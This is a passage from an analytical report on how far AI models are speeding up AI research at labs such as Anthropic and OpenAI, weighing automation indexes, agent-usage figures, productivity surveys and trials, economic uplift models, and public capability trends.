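News reports also give different starting points for the rise to 26%. Mint and Business Today put the share that Claude led at less than 1% in February. A Reuters story in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, puts it at 1% in March, while an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, says it was "none" in February. The share was most likely a fraction of a percent in February, which rounds down to none, and about 1% in March. On either starting date,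 nearly all of the rise to 26% came within about five months.

The rise is so steep partly because the index sorts work into levels. Suppose a job counts as AL4 if a person intervenes no more than once, and half of a lab's jobs currently need two interventions. A new model that needs only slightly less help could move all of those jobs into AL4, raising its share by 50 percentage points. A model could also get much better at work that stays within one level without changing the 26% figure.

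The share of work led by Claude didn't rise as soon as staff had a much better model. Researchers at Anthropic were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March, when Claude led only about 1% of the work. The later rise could reflect newer models, or staff gradually learning to hand over whole jobs instead of parts. The index can't separate these causes.

Claude's share of the labor is lower than 90%, because the 90% includes work at the "collaborates" level, where people still direct the work closely and make the decisions. If Claude did 85% of the labor where it leads, half where it collaborates and a fifth in everything else, it would do about 56% of the labor overall. Those three proportions are guesses, but any plausible ones would give a total well below 90%.

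Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and the line between collaborating and leading is especially hard to draw. A researcher who redirects an agent three times in an afternoon might reasonably describe the agent as doing either. Slack messages can also mislead a model that reads them, because people often write about the surprising things an agent did and may not mention the hour they spent checking its work. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by having outside researchers rate a sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings.

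The absence of any AL5 work is probably the firmest of the three results, because one clear human decision is enough to rule a job out. Mint describes Anthropic's version of this level as requiring an AI to identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without any human involvement. This is slightly stricter than Epoch AI's wording, which allows a little human involvement. An outside assessment is consistent with this result. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

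So the index is evidence that models assist with development on a large scale, and evidence against their doing it autonomously, at least at Anthropic as of August. Epoch AI warns, though, that its list describes how people do research today. An AI-run lab might never need to write a memo summarizing its findings, or might make progress in ways not on the list.

### Counting agents

In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. If 30,000 of them ran day and night, each made about 45 decisions an hour, so they were evidently not idle.

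Thirty thousand agents do not equal 30,000 extra employees, because a researcher can set ten agents to work on the same bug and keep one answer. An agent can also start others for small tasks, such as searching a folder, and each of them may count toward the total for a few minutes. Not all of the work makes models more capable. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research and development supported safety work, compared with about 6% for all AI research and development. The Business Times reports that these percentages are conservative, because when computing power advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work.

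OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 "agent-workdays," each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the total time people worked, so the ratio at least tripled over the summer.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. The ratio is also less dramatic than it looks because agents can run overnight. Three eight-hour workdays make 24 hours, so OpenAI would get a ratio of roughly 3.1 if each researcher at work kept a single agent running around the clock.

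Agent use is very uneven. At OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in August, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. A minority of heavy users must therefore account for much of the agents' running time. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

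OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases. Output increased in every category between January and August, including technical help and the monitoring of runs. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. These figures show how agents divide their own effort, but not how much of OpenAI's total work they do, because people's thinking, meetings and decisions leave no comparable record. When agents write very little about high-level planning, we can infer that people do most of it, but not what percentage.

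### OpenAI's automated research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, The Information reported, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki predicted that the company would have systems that could do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements."

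OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that works on "well-defined research tasks" under human direction and can manage some jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. Well-defined tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, because someone else has already decided what to ask and what would count as an answer. Such a system would be at roughly AL3 or AL4 on Epoch AI's scale.

The announcement contains no pass mark, such as a set of tasks and a success rate that an intern would need to reach. The closest evidence is an analysis of jobs that researchers gave to agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each job would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and it left out jobs where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful jobs estimated at four to eight hours, which is well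 short of a few days, needed at least one intervention by a person. These results are consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction, but the lack of a pass mark gave OpenAI a lot of freedom in deciding when it had met its target.

One researcher's opinion also fits the claim, though this is limited evidence. Before the announcement, Noam Brown of OpenAI told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest model, over a human intern for most tasks.

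If researchers keep the difficult research for themselves and hand over only the jobs they expect an agent to manage, agents can have a high success rate without doing a large share of the work.

OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Kahn describes it as a system that would set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI says it should work under human supervision, so a system could meet this goal without being autonomous. OpenAI's claim of "strong progress" toward the goal is a forecast about a system that doesn't exist yet. A success with well-defined tasks in 2026 is limited evidence for a system that would have to define its own tasks.

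### What the companies have measured and what they have only stated

Anthropic's count of merged lines and OpenAI's counts of running time and spending are the easiest figures to trust, but they reveal the least about research because they don't show whether the work was worth doing. Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring how much research models do, but much of the measurement in both cases depends on AI systems judging other AI systems' work. A shared flaw, such as a tendency to accept confident reports of success, could inflate both companies' figures.

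Other claims, such as the "early signs" of recursive self-improvement (RSI) that OpenAI reported in its June policy paper, have no published measurement behind them. The company's September post gave figures for agent use, code and experiments, but said only that these fit a "broader impression" among many staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its specific metrics. For example, it reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its computing power had also grown a great deal, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

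Anthropic's statements have a similar gap. In May 2026, the company committed to publishing more detailed information about how its work had sped up, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The index it published in September measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much the work has sped up. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. For now, the main evidence on speed at Anthropic comes from staff estimates of their own productivity and from METR's investigation.

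Ranking the two labs on these numbers would be a mistake, because OpenAI hasn't reported what share of its work agents lead, and Anthropic hasn't reported how its agents' running time compares with its staff's. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish figures like its own, using a public method, so that people could compare labs. A common measure would be fairly easy to set up, since both companies already draw on Epoch AI's list of tasks. They could agree on a sample of tasks, weight each by the hours people used to spend on it, and have the same outside raters judge both labs.

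Google DeepMind and xAI have said much less. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. That figure is now old, and it covered all of Google, where most work is unrelated to training Gemini. Google DeepMind has been more specific about AlphaEvolve, but it has described particular successes, not the share of total work the system does. xAI's main statement is still Elon Musk's remark that each model is built by the one before it. He didn't say which jobs the older model did, so this could mean anything from writing some code to running most of the project. Both labs may use their models as heavily as Anthropic does, but they haven't published enough for outsiders to tell.

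### Why 90% of the work doesn't mean ten times the speed

If models do 90% of the work, people have a tenth as much left to do. But the team would be ten times faster only if the models' part took no time and needed no checking, and if nothing else had been holding the team up.

Suppose a project needs 100 hours of labor and 50 hours of waiting for chips and for test runs to finish. Models can now do 90 of the 100 hours of labor, and they work four times as fast as people. People still spend the remaining 10 hours making decisions, plus another 15 hours checking the models' work.

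| | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Labor that models take over | 90 | 22.5 |
| Labor that people still do | 10 | 10 |
| Checking the models' work | 0 | 15 |
| Waiting for chips and test runs | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 97.5 |

The project finishes about 1.5 times as fast, even though models do 90% of the original labor. Faster models wouldn't change this much. If they did their part instantly, the project would still take 75 hours, making it only twice as fast as before.

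When one part of a process speeds up, the parts that haven't sped up limit the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code, and staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed code changes before they are merged. When it tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This reduces the work for human reviewers, but Claude misses too many bugs to replace them. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power to become a tighter limit.

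Measured progress has also sped up by far less than tenfold. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The example understates one benefit. People now spend 25 hours on the project instead of 100, so they can start on something else while the models work and the test runs finish. A team with enough chips could run four such projects with the labor that one used to need. Each would still take 97.5 hours, but the team would learn four times as much per hour of its own labor if the extra projects were as promising as the first. If the chips were already fully in use, the extra projects would have to wait.

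## From faster tasks to faster research

A researcher's speed-up on single tasks overstates the lab's speed-up for the same reasons, and also because some of the tasks may not matter much. Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI help than without it. Estimates of uplift differ because people measure it at different points between the single task and the finished model. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, they range from about 1.5x to 4x.

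### Four meanings of uplift

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguished four notions of uplift in an April 2026 Redwood Research article, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The example of an imaginary team shows how much they can differ.

Suppose everyone on the team works a 40-hour week. A typical member spends 30 hours on planning, meetings and interpreting results, where AI doesn't help. She spends another 5 hours directing an agent to write experiment code that would take her 30 hours by hand. In the last 5 hours, she has an agent build dashboards and extra charts that would take her 60 hours by hand but add nothing to the research.

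| Notion | What it asks | This team |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | If staff lost AI but worked X times as fast at everything, what X would make up for the loss? | 1.5 |
| Parallel labor acceleration | If the company lost AI but had X times as many staff, with similar skills and knowledge, what X would make up for the loss? | 2 |
| Current work acceleration | How many times as long would last week's work have taken without AI? | 3 |
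| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work did AI do? | 75% |

Doing the week's work without AI would take 120 hours instead of 40, so current work acceleration is 3. The AI did 90 of those 120 hours' worth of work, or 75%. But only 60 hours' worth of the week's work was useful, and a person without AI could do that much in the same 40 hours by working 1.5 times as fast.

The parallel figure also requires an assumption about how much extra people help. Doubling the team doesn't double its output, because new staff have to coordinate and some experiments can't start until others finish. If doubling the team helps only as much as making everyone 1.5 times as fast, then a 1.5-fold speedup corresponds to a parallel labor acceleration of 2.

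The fraction of work is the easiest figure to misread, because the AI did 75% of the work but the team's gain was only 50%. The AI's share would be close to 100% if it were measured in lines of code. Greenblatt prefers serial labor acceleration for judging how close a lab is to automating its research, and notes that parallel acceleration is worth much less than serial acceleration of the same size.

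### What staff report

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Some of that work was useful but tedious, such as tests and documentation, and some was closer to the dashboards in the example. Most of the gain came from producing more rather than spending less time. Some people spent more time on tasks where they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

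Anthropic got a much higher figure in March 2026, when it polled 130 people on its research teams about how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most of the dashboards. But the figure is for output, and a team can run four times as many experiments without learning four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question.

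Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the serial labor acceleration was 4x. With low confidence, he guessed about 1.55x for all technical work and 1.75x for research engineering. He believed that the estimates of Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail were closer to 1.5x than to 4x. He also criticized Anthropic for first publishing the figure without explaining what the poll asked or how long people spent on it. If he came to believe the 4x figure, he would shorten his median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3.

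Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside the big labs. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected speed to increase more than value, because AI makes some low-value tasks so quick that people start doing them.

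Two of the value questions resemble Greenblatt's notions of serial and parallel labor acceleration. The serial question asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. The parallel question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. The parallel question should produce higher numbers, since copies have to coordinate, but METR found no clear sign that it did. Respondents probably don't distinguish these ideas as finely as the question writers do.

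The sample was not representative either. METR found people through GitHub, university directories, social media and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the earlier research on how people misjudge AI's help, or because they overcorrected for that error.

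Still, METR's results show the same upward trend as Anthropic's surveys. METR's respondents put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. The levels are harder to compare because METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents thought about the tasks they now do with AI, not the ones they would have done without it. If so, part of the 4x is acceleration of their current work.

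By October 2026, the gains people reported in informal Slack polls at Anthropic had reached about 12x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain is not the same as the company's gain.

### What happened when METR timed developers

People can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial from early 2025 with 16 developers and 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features. The tasks took about two hours each and came from large projects that the developers had worked on for five years on average.

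Developers first listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because they described the tasks before the coin flip, a developer with AI couldn't look more productive by choosing easier ones or by writing more code than a task required.

The tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a cut, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

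The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor that more than half of them had never tried before, and today's agents are far more capable. The trial still matters because the developers misjudged their own speed. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error in March 2026, the correct figure for their 4x estimate would have been about 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the error is still that size, and the Anthropic staff had much more practice with AI than the developers in the trial.

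METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI, the kind that would have shown the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Some developers worked on something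 else while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably. Such trials were the best check on self-reports, and they became unreliable just as the self-reported gains became large.

Adjusting every staff survey downward would be too simple. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In its May 2026 review, METR objected that the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had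 to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

Several features of that survey could have led staff to understate what the model could do. Anthropic told them in the opening lines that it would use their answers to help rule a risk threshold in or out, and one table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see." Five of the 16 initially chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR criticized Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

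METR agreed that the risk was very low but relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use. It also pointed out that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large acceleration.

### Why faster coding is not faster research

Suppose the developers' reports about coding are accurate. Coding is still only part of research, and Amdahl's law puts a number on the limit this creates:

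overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part AI speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that part has become. If a researcher used to spend half the week coding and now codes eight times as fast, the whole week's work goes about 1.8 times as fast, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, the work would go only twice as fast.

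The limit also applies when work passes from one person to another, as Anthropic found when code review became a bottleneck. If a team's engineers write 20 changes a day and its reviewers can check 30, the team merges 20. If Claude helps the engineers write 80, each can truthfully report a fourfold gain, but the team merges only 30, 1.5 times as many as before. An even better coding model would then add nothing, while doubling the reviewers' speed would double the team's output. Anthropic's merged code per person has risen about eightfold, so review can't be holding output near its old level. Either reviewers have become much faster or they are checking less carefully.

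The limit depends on how much of research AI can't speed up. Anthropic argues that this part is small, because breakthroughs are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If AI can speed up 90% of the work rather than half, the limit is 10x instead of 2x. But that share isn't fixed, because the more work researchers delegate to AI, the more they have to check.

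Amdahl's law describes a fixed mix of work, whereas people tend to do more of whatever has become cheap. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) allowed for this when he estimated the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from the eightfold rise in code. By uplift he meant serial labor acceleration. His simplest model is a standard one from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

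The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa puts it at one half, roughly the median answer from people he asked. If researchers produce eight times as much code and do the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

In this model, extra code can make up for a shortage of other work to a moderate degree. Kwa also tried a more general version in which that degree varies. Economists call this degree the elasticity of substitution. It is low for inputs that are needed together, such as left and right shoes, and high for inputs that can replace each other, such as butter and margarine.

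| How well code replaces other work (elasticity) | Coding speed-up needed for 8x code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time into that other work, so the amount of code can rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same rise.

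Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code, which doesn't fit a strict bottleneck, where extra code is useless without a matching amount of other work. Under such a bottleneck, researchers would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code, because even instant coding would only let them double their other work. Either code can partly replace other work, or a lot of the new code isn't worth much.

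If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, Kwa estimates that the uplift falls to between about 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. When Kwa also corrects for this, using a middle value of 1.83, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem to him much wordier. He is less sure how much of the rise comes from code that people write because it has become easy or fun. His examples from METR include building a tool that draws a map of every task in a project, and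 redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone. The uplift would be higher if AI also helped with other work. A 1.3x gain there would raise the estimate from his simplest model from 2.83x to 3.22x. His colleague Nate Rush agreed that a 2x uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had relied too heavily on one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x than 8x. With that smaller increase, Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift of only about 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

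An uplift above 2x at Anthropic by mid-2026 is therefore plausible, but I would not make a stronger claim, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the value of a line of code.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Researchers who work four times as fast still share the same chips. Greenblatt estimates the effect with a formula:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor is the serial labor acceleration, and compute is the factor by which the lab's computing power for experiments has increased. The exponents add to 1, so if staff worked four times as fast and had four times the computing power, research would go four times as fast. If only the staff sped up, research would go 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

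This research mainly yields better algorithms, which get more capability from the same amount of computing power. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the other third to larger training runs, which need more chips and don't grow just because researchers work faster:

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

A labor factor of 4 therefore makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Kwa's factor of 2.5 gives about 1.4, and Greenblatt's own 1.55 gives about 1.2. The last figure is within the 1.15x to 1.3x speed-up that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

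The calculation also works in reverse, starting from METR's estimate of 1.9x for Anthropic's models. Subtracting the third that comes from larger training runs leaves 1.57, and dividing that by two-thirds gives a research speed of 2.35. If faster staff were the only cause, the labor factor would have to be 2.35^(1/0.55), or about 4.7, which is equivalent to everyone working 4.7 times as fast. That is above the March poll and far above Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates, although all three predate the models Anthropic was using in the autumn.

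Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the compute exponent changing to keep the total at 1. The results differ widely:

| Labor exponent | Research speed with a labor factor of 4 | Overall progress with a labor factor of 4 | Labor factor needed for 1.9x overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 17 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 4.7 |
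| 0.7 | 2.65 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

With the lowest exponent, chips limit research so much that even the 12x from the Slack polls would be too little to explain METR's figure, while with the highest, slightly less than the March poll's 4x would explain it. Even a perfect survey of Anthropic's staff would therefore leave the effect on progress quite uncertain, unless someone also found out how much research slows when experiments wait for chips.

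Anthropic seems to have assumed that labor matters even less. When it introduced Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was 4x, that means about 40x, while 5.3x would be enough under Greenblatt's formula. The formula gives 40x only if the labor exponent is about 0.25, which is below the range he considers plausible. Greenblatt suggested, more charitably, that Anthropic may have meant only that its poll, which mostly captures impressions, might show 40x by the time progress had doubled. He asked the company to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it.

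The formula also leaves out diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so a lab may need more research effort each year just to keep progress steady. Labs do keep adding chips, and Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by itself would raise research effort about 1.6-fold. Another reason the labor factor of 4.7 is only a rough guide is that the formula compares a lab using AI with the same lab on the same day without it. METR's 1.9x instead compares Anthropic now with Anthropic before October 2025, when its staff already had some help from Claude.

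"Progress" may also mean different things in the two cases. Greenblatt's scale combines better algorithms with larger training runs, while METR's figure tracks scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If Anthropic put its extra research effort into the kinds of tasks that benchmarks cover, the index could rise 1.9 times as fast while overall progress, as Greenblatt defines it, sped up by much less. The index could also understate a gain in abilities that few benchmarks test, such as choosing which experiment to run.

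## What public capability trends show

Outsiders can avoid the uncertainty in staff productivity estimates by looking at the models themselves. If AI is speeding up AI development, released models should be improving faster than they used to.

One very good model doesn't show that the rate of progress has increased. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 14 points a year. An unusually large model might add 7 extra points once, after which progress continues at the old rate, or the rate itself might double to 28 points a year. The table gives the points gained in each case.

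| Months later | Old trend continues | One-off jump of 7 points | Rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| 12 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| 24 | 28 | 35 | 56 |

For the first six months, the gain from the one-off jump appears at least as large as the gain from the doubled rate of progress, and only results from later models can distinguish the two.

### The acceleration of 2024

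Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough public test for a change of slope. It covers four measures: the ECI, METR's "time horizon" (roughly, the length of software task a model can complete), an index based on several math benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

A flexible enough curve can fit any set of past scores, including their random variation. Epoch AI therefore judged eight curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the curve's errors on models from the following six months, then added one more model and repeated. The simplest candidate was a straight line. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length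 before answering, and one for all other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines fit the data best, and a single straight line fit worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the study doesn't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

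The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted scores best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs haven't trained for much. A break in the trend would also be hard to detect, since the benchmark has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover programming and math, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on research judgment may have been slower.

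This acceleration came too early to be good evidence of self-improvement, because in 2024 Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. The likelier cause is that labs changed their methods, using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power on each answer. The rate of progress can therefore more than double without models doing much of the research, and a steeper curve in 2026 could have a similar explanation.

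### A straight line until June 2026

Epoch AI later measured the new trend with data up to September 2026. Thirteen reasoning models had each set a new ECI record on release, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Their scores rose linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models.

During those 21 months, models went from writing little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, yet the trend line stayed straight. This is evidence against a large AI-driven acceleration at the public frontier before the summer of 2026. It doesn't rule out a smaller one, because improvements get harder to find and the line might have flattened without AI help.

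The line is also weak evidence about Anthropic in particular, because only one of the thirteen record-setting models came from Anthropic. Ten came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. A lab that is behind can speed up for some time before its models set new records.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, many people thought Anthropic had sped up in this way. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The new model scored about 8 points higher on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic's models had been gaining a little under 16 points a year, so this was about six months' progress.

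Anthropic itself calculated a wider range by fitting a trend line with a bend and comparing the slopes before and after it. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

The higher figure is very weak evidence of a new trend. Only Mythos Preview came after Opus 4.6, so the slope is little more than the size of the jump divided by the two months between the announcements. The figure also depends on where Anthropic put the bend, and it is highest when the bend is just before the jump.

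Over such a short period, the choice of dates greatly affects the estimated rate of progress. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that counting from a full release a month later makes the same gain six months' progress in three months. Counting from the day staff first used each model would change the figure again.

Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance, catching up with competitors and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. A lab can increase model size that much only occasionally, because each such increase needs several times as many chips.

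The choice of index may matter too. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and long agentic tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's depend more on math. An outside conversion to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos Preview at about 161, which Todd thought slightly too high. That was close to Epoch AI's industry-wide trend line, then at about 159.5. The conversion used Anthropic's own scores, so it was not an independent test. But the result fits the idea that Anthropic was catching up, since Opus 4.5 had been about 4 points below the industry's line and Opus 4.6 about 2. Todd still gives more weight to Anthropic's version because he considers coding ability more important for starting a feedback loop.

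Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from human research done without significant help from the models of the time. It withheld the details from the public but shared more with outside reviewers. The company had an interest in this conclusion because its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. But Todd reached a similar conclusion from Greenblatt's estimate of staff productivity gains, which implies that overall progress sped up only about 1.2 times.

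Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was back on the company's old trend. That suggests Mythos Preview was the first of a larger class of model, not the start of a faster trend. Opus 4.7 came out far too soon to show whether Mythos Preview later sped up Anthropic's research.

### The models of autumn 2026

Todd wanted to see whether the next one or two big releases would also beat the ECI trend. In June, Claude Fable 5 beat it by half a point. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, about 3 points above the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174, compared with the 168 projected by the trend, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

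A score 6 points above the trend line is about five months ahead of the old trend. It is also at the top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new record-setting models to fall, so a score this high would have had about a one-in-twenty chance if the old trend had continued. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose at about 27 points a year, nearly double the old rate. But the first model clearly above the line came out only in September, so it is too early to tell whether the trend has sped up or this was a one-off jump.

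Public scores for Anthropic's models alone go back further:

| Models compared | Period | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2024 to November 2025 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 | November 2025 to July 2026 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2025 to November 2026 | 25 |

In the last row, Anthropic's released models have improved almost 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure matches METR's estimate from inside the company, but it mixes several effects. Fable 5.2 gained about 10 points more than the industry trend line over the same year, and roughly 4 of those only made up for Anthropic's late start. It also appears to belong to the larger class of models that began with Mythos Preview. Among the Opus models, the rate rose by a factor of only 1.3, and an error of 3 points in either score, within Epoch AI's margins,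 could erase that increase.

High index scores also don't guarantee equally good research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the index.

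### How long a task models can finish

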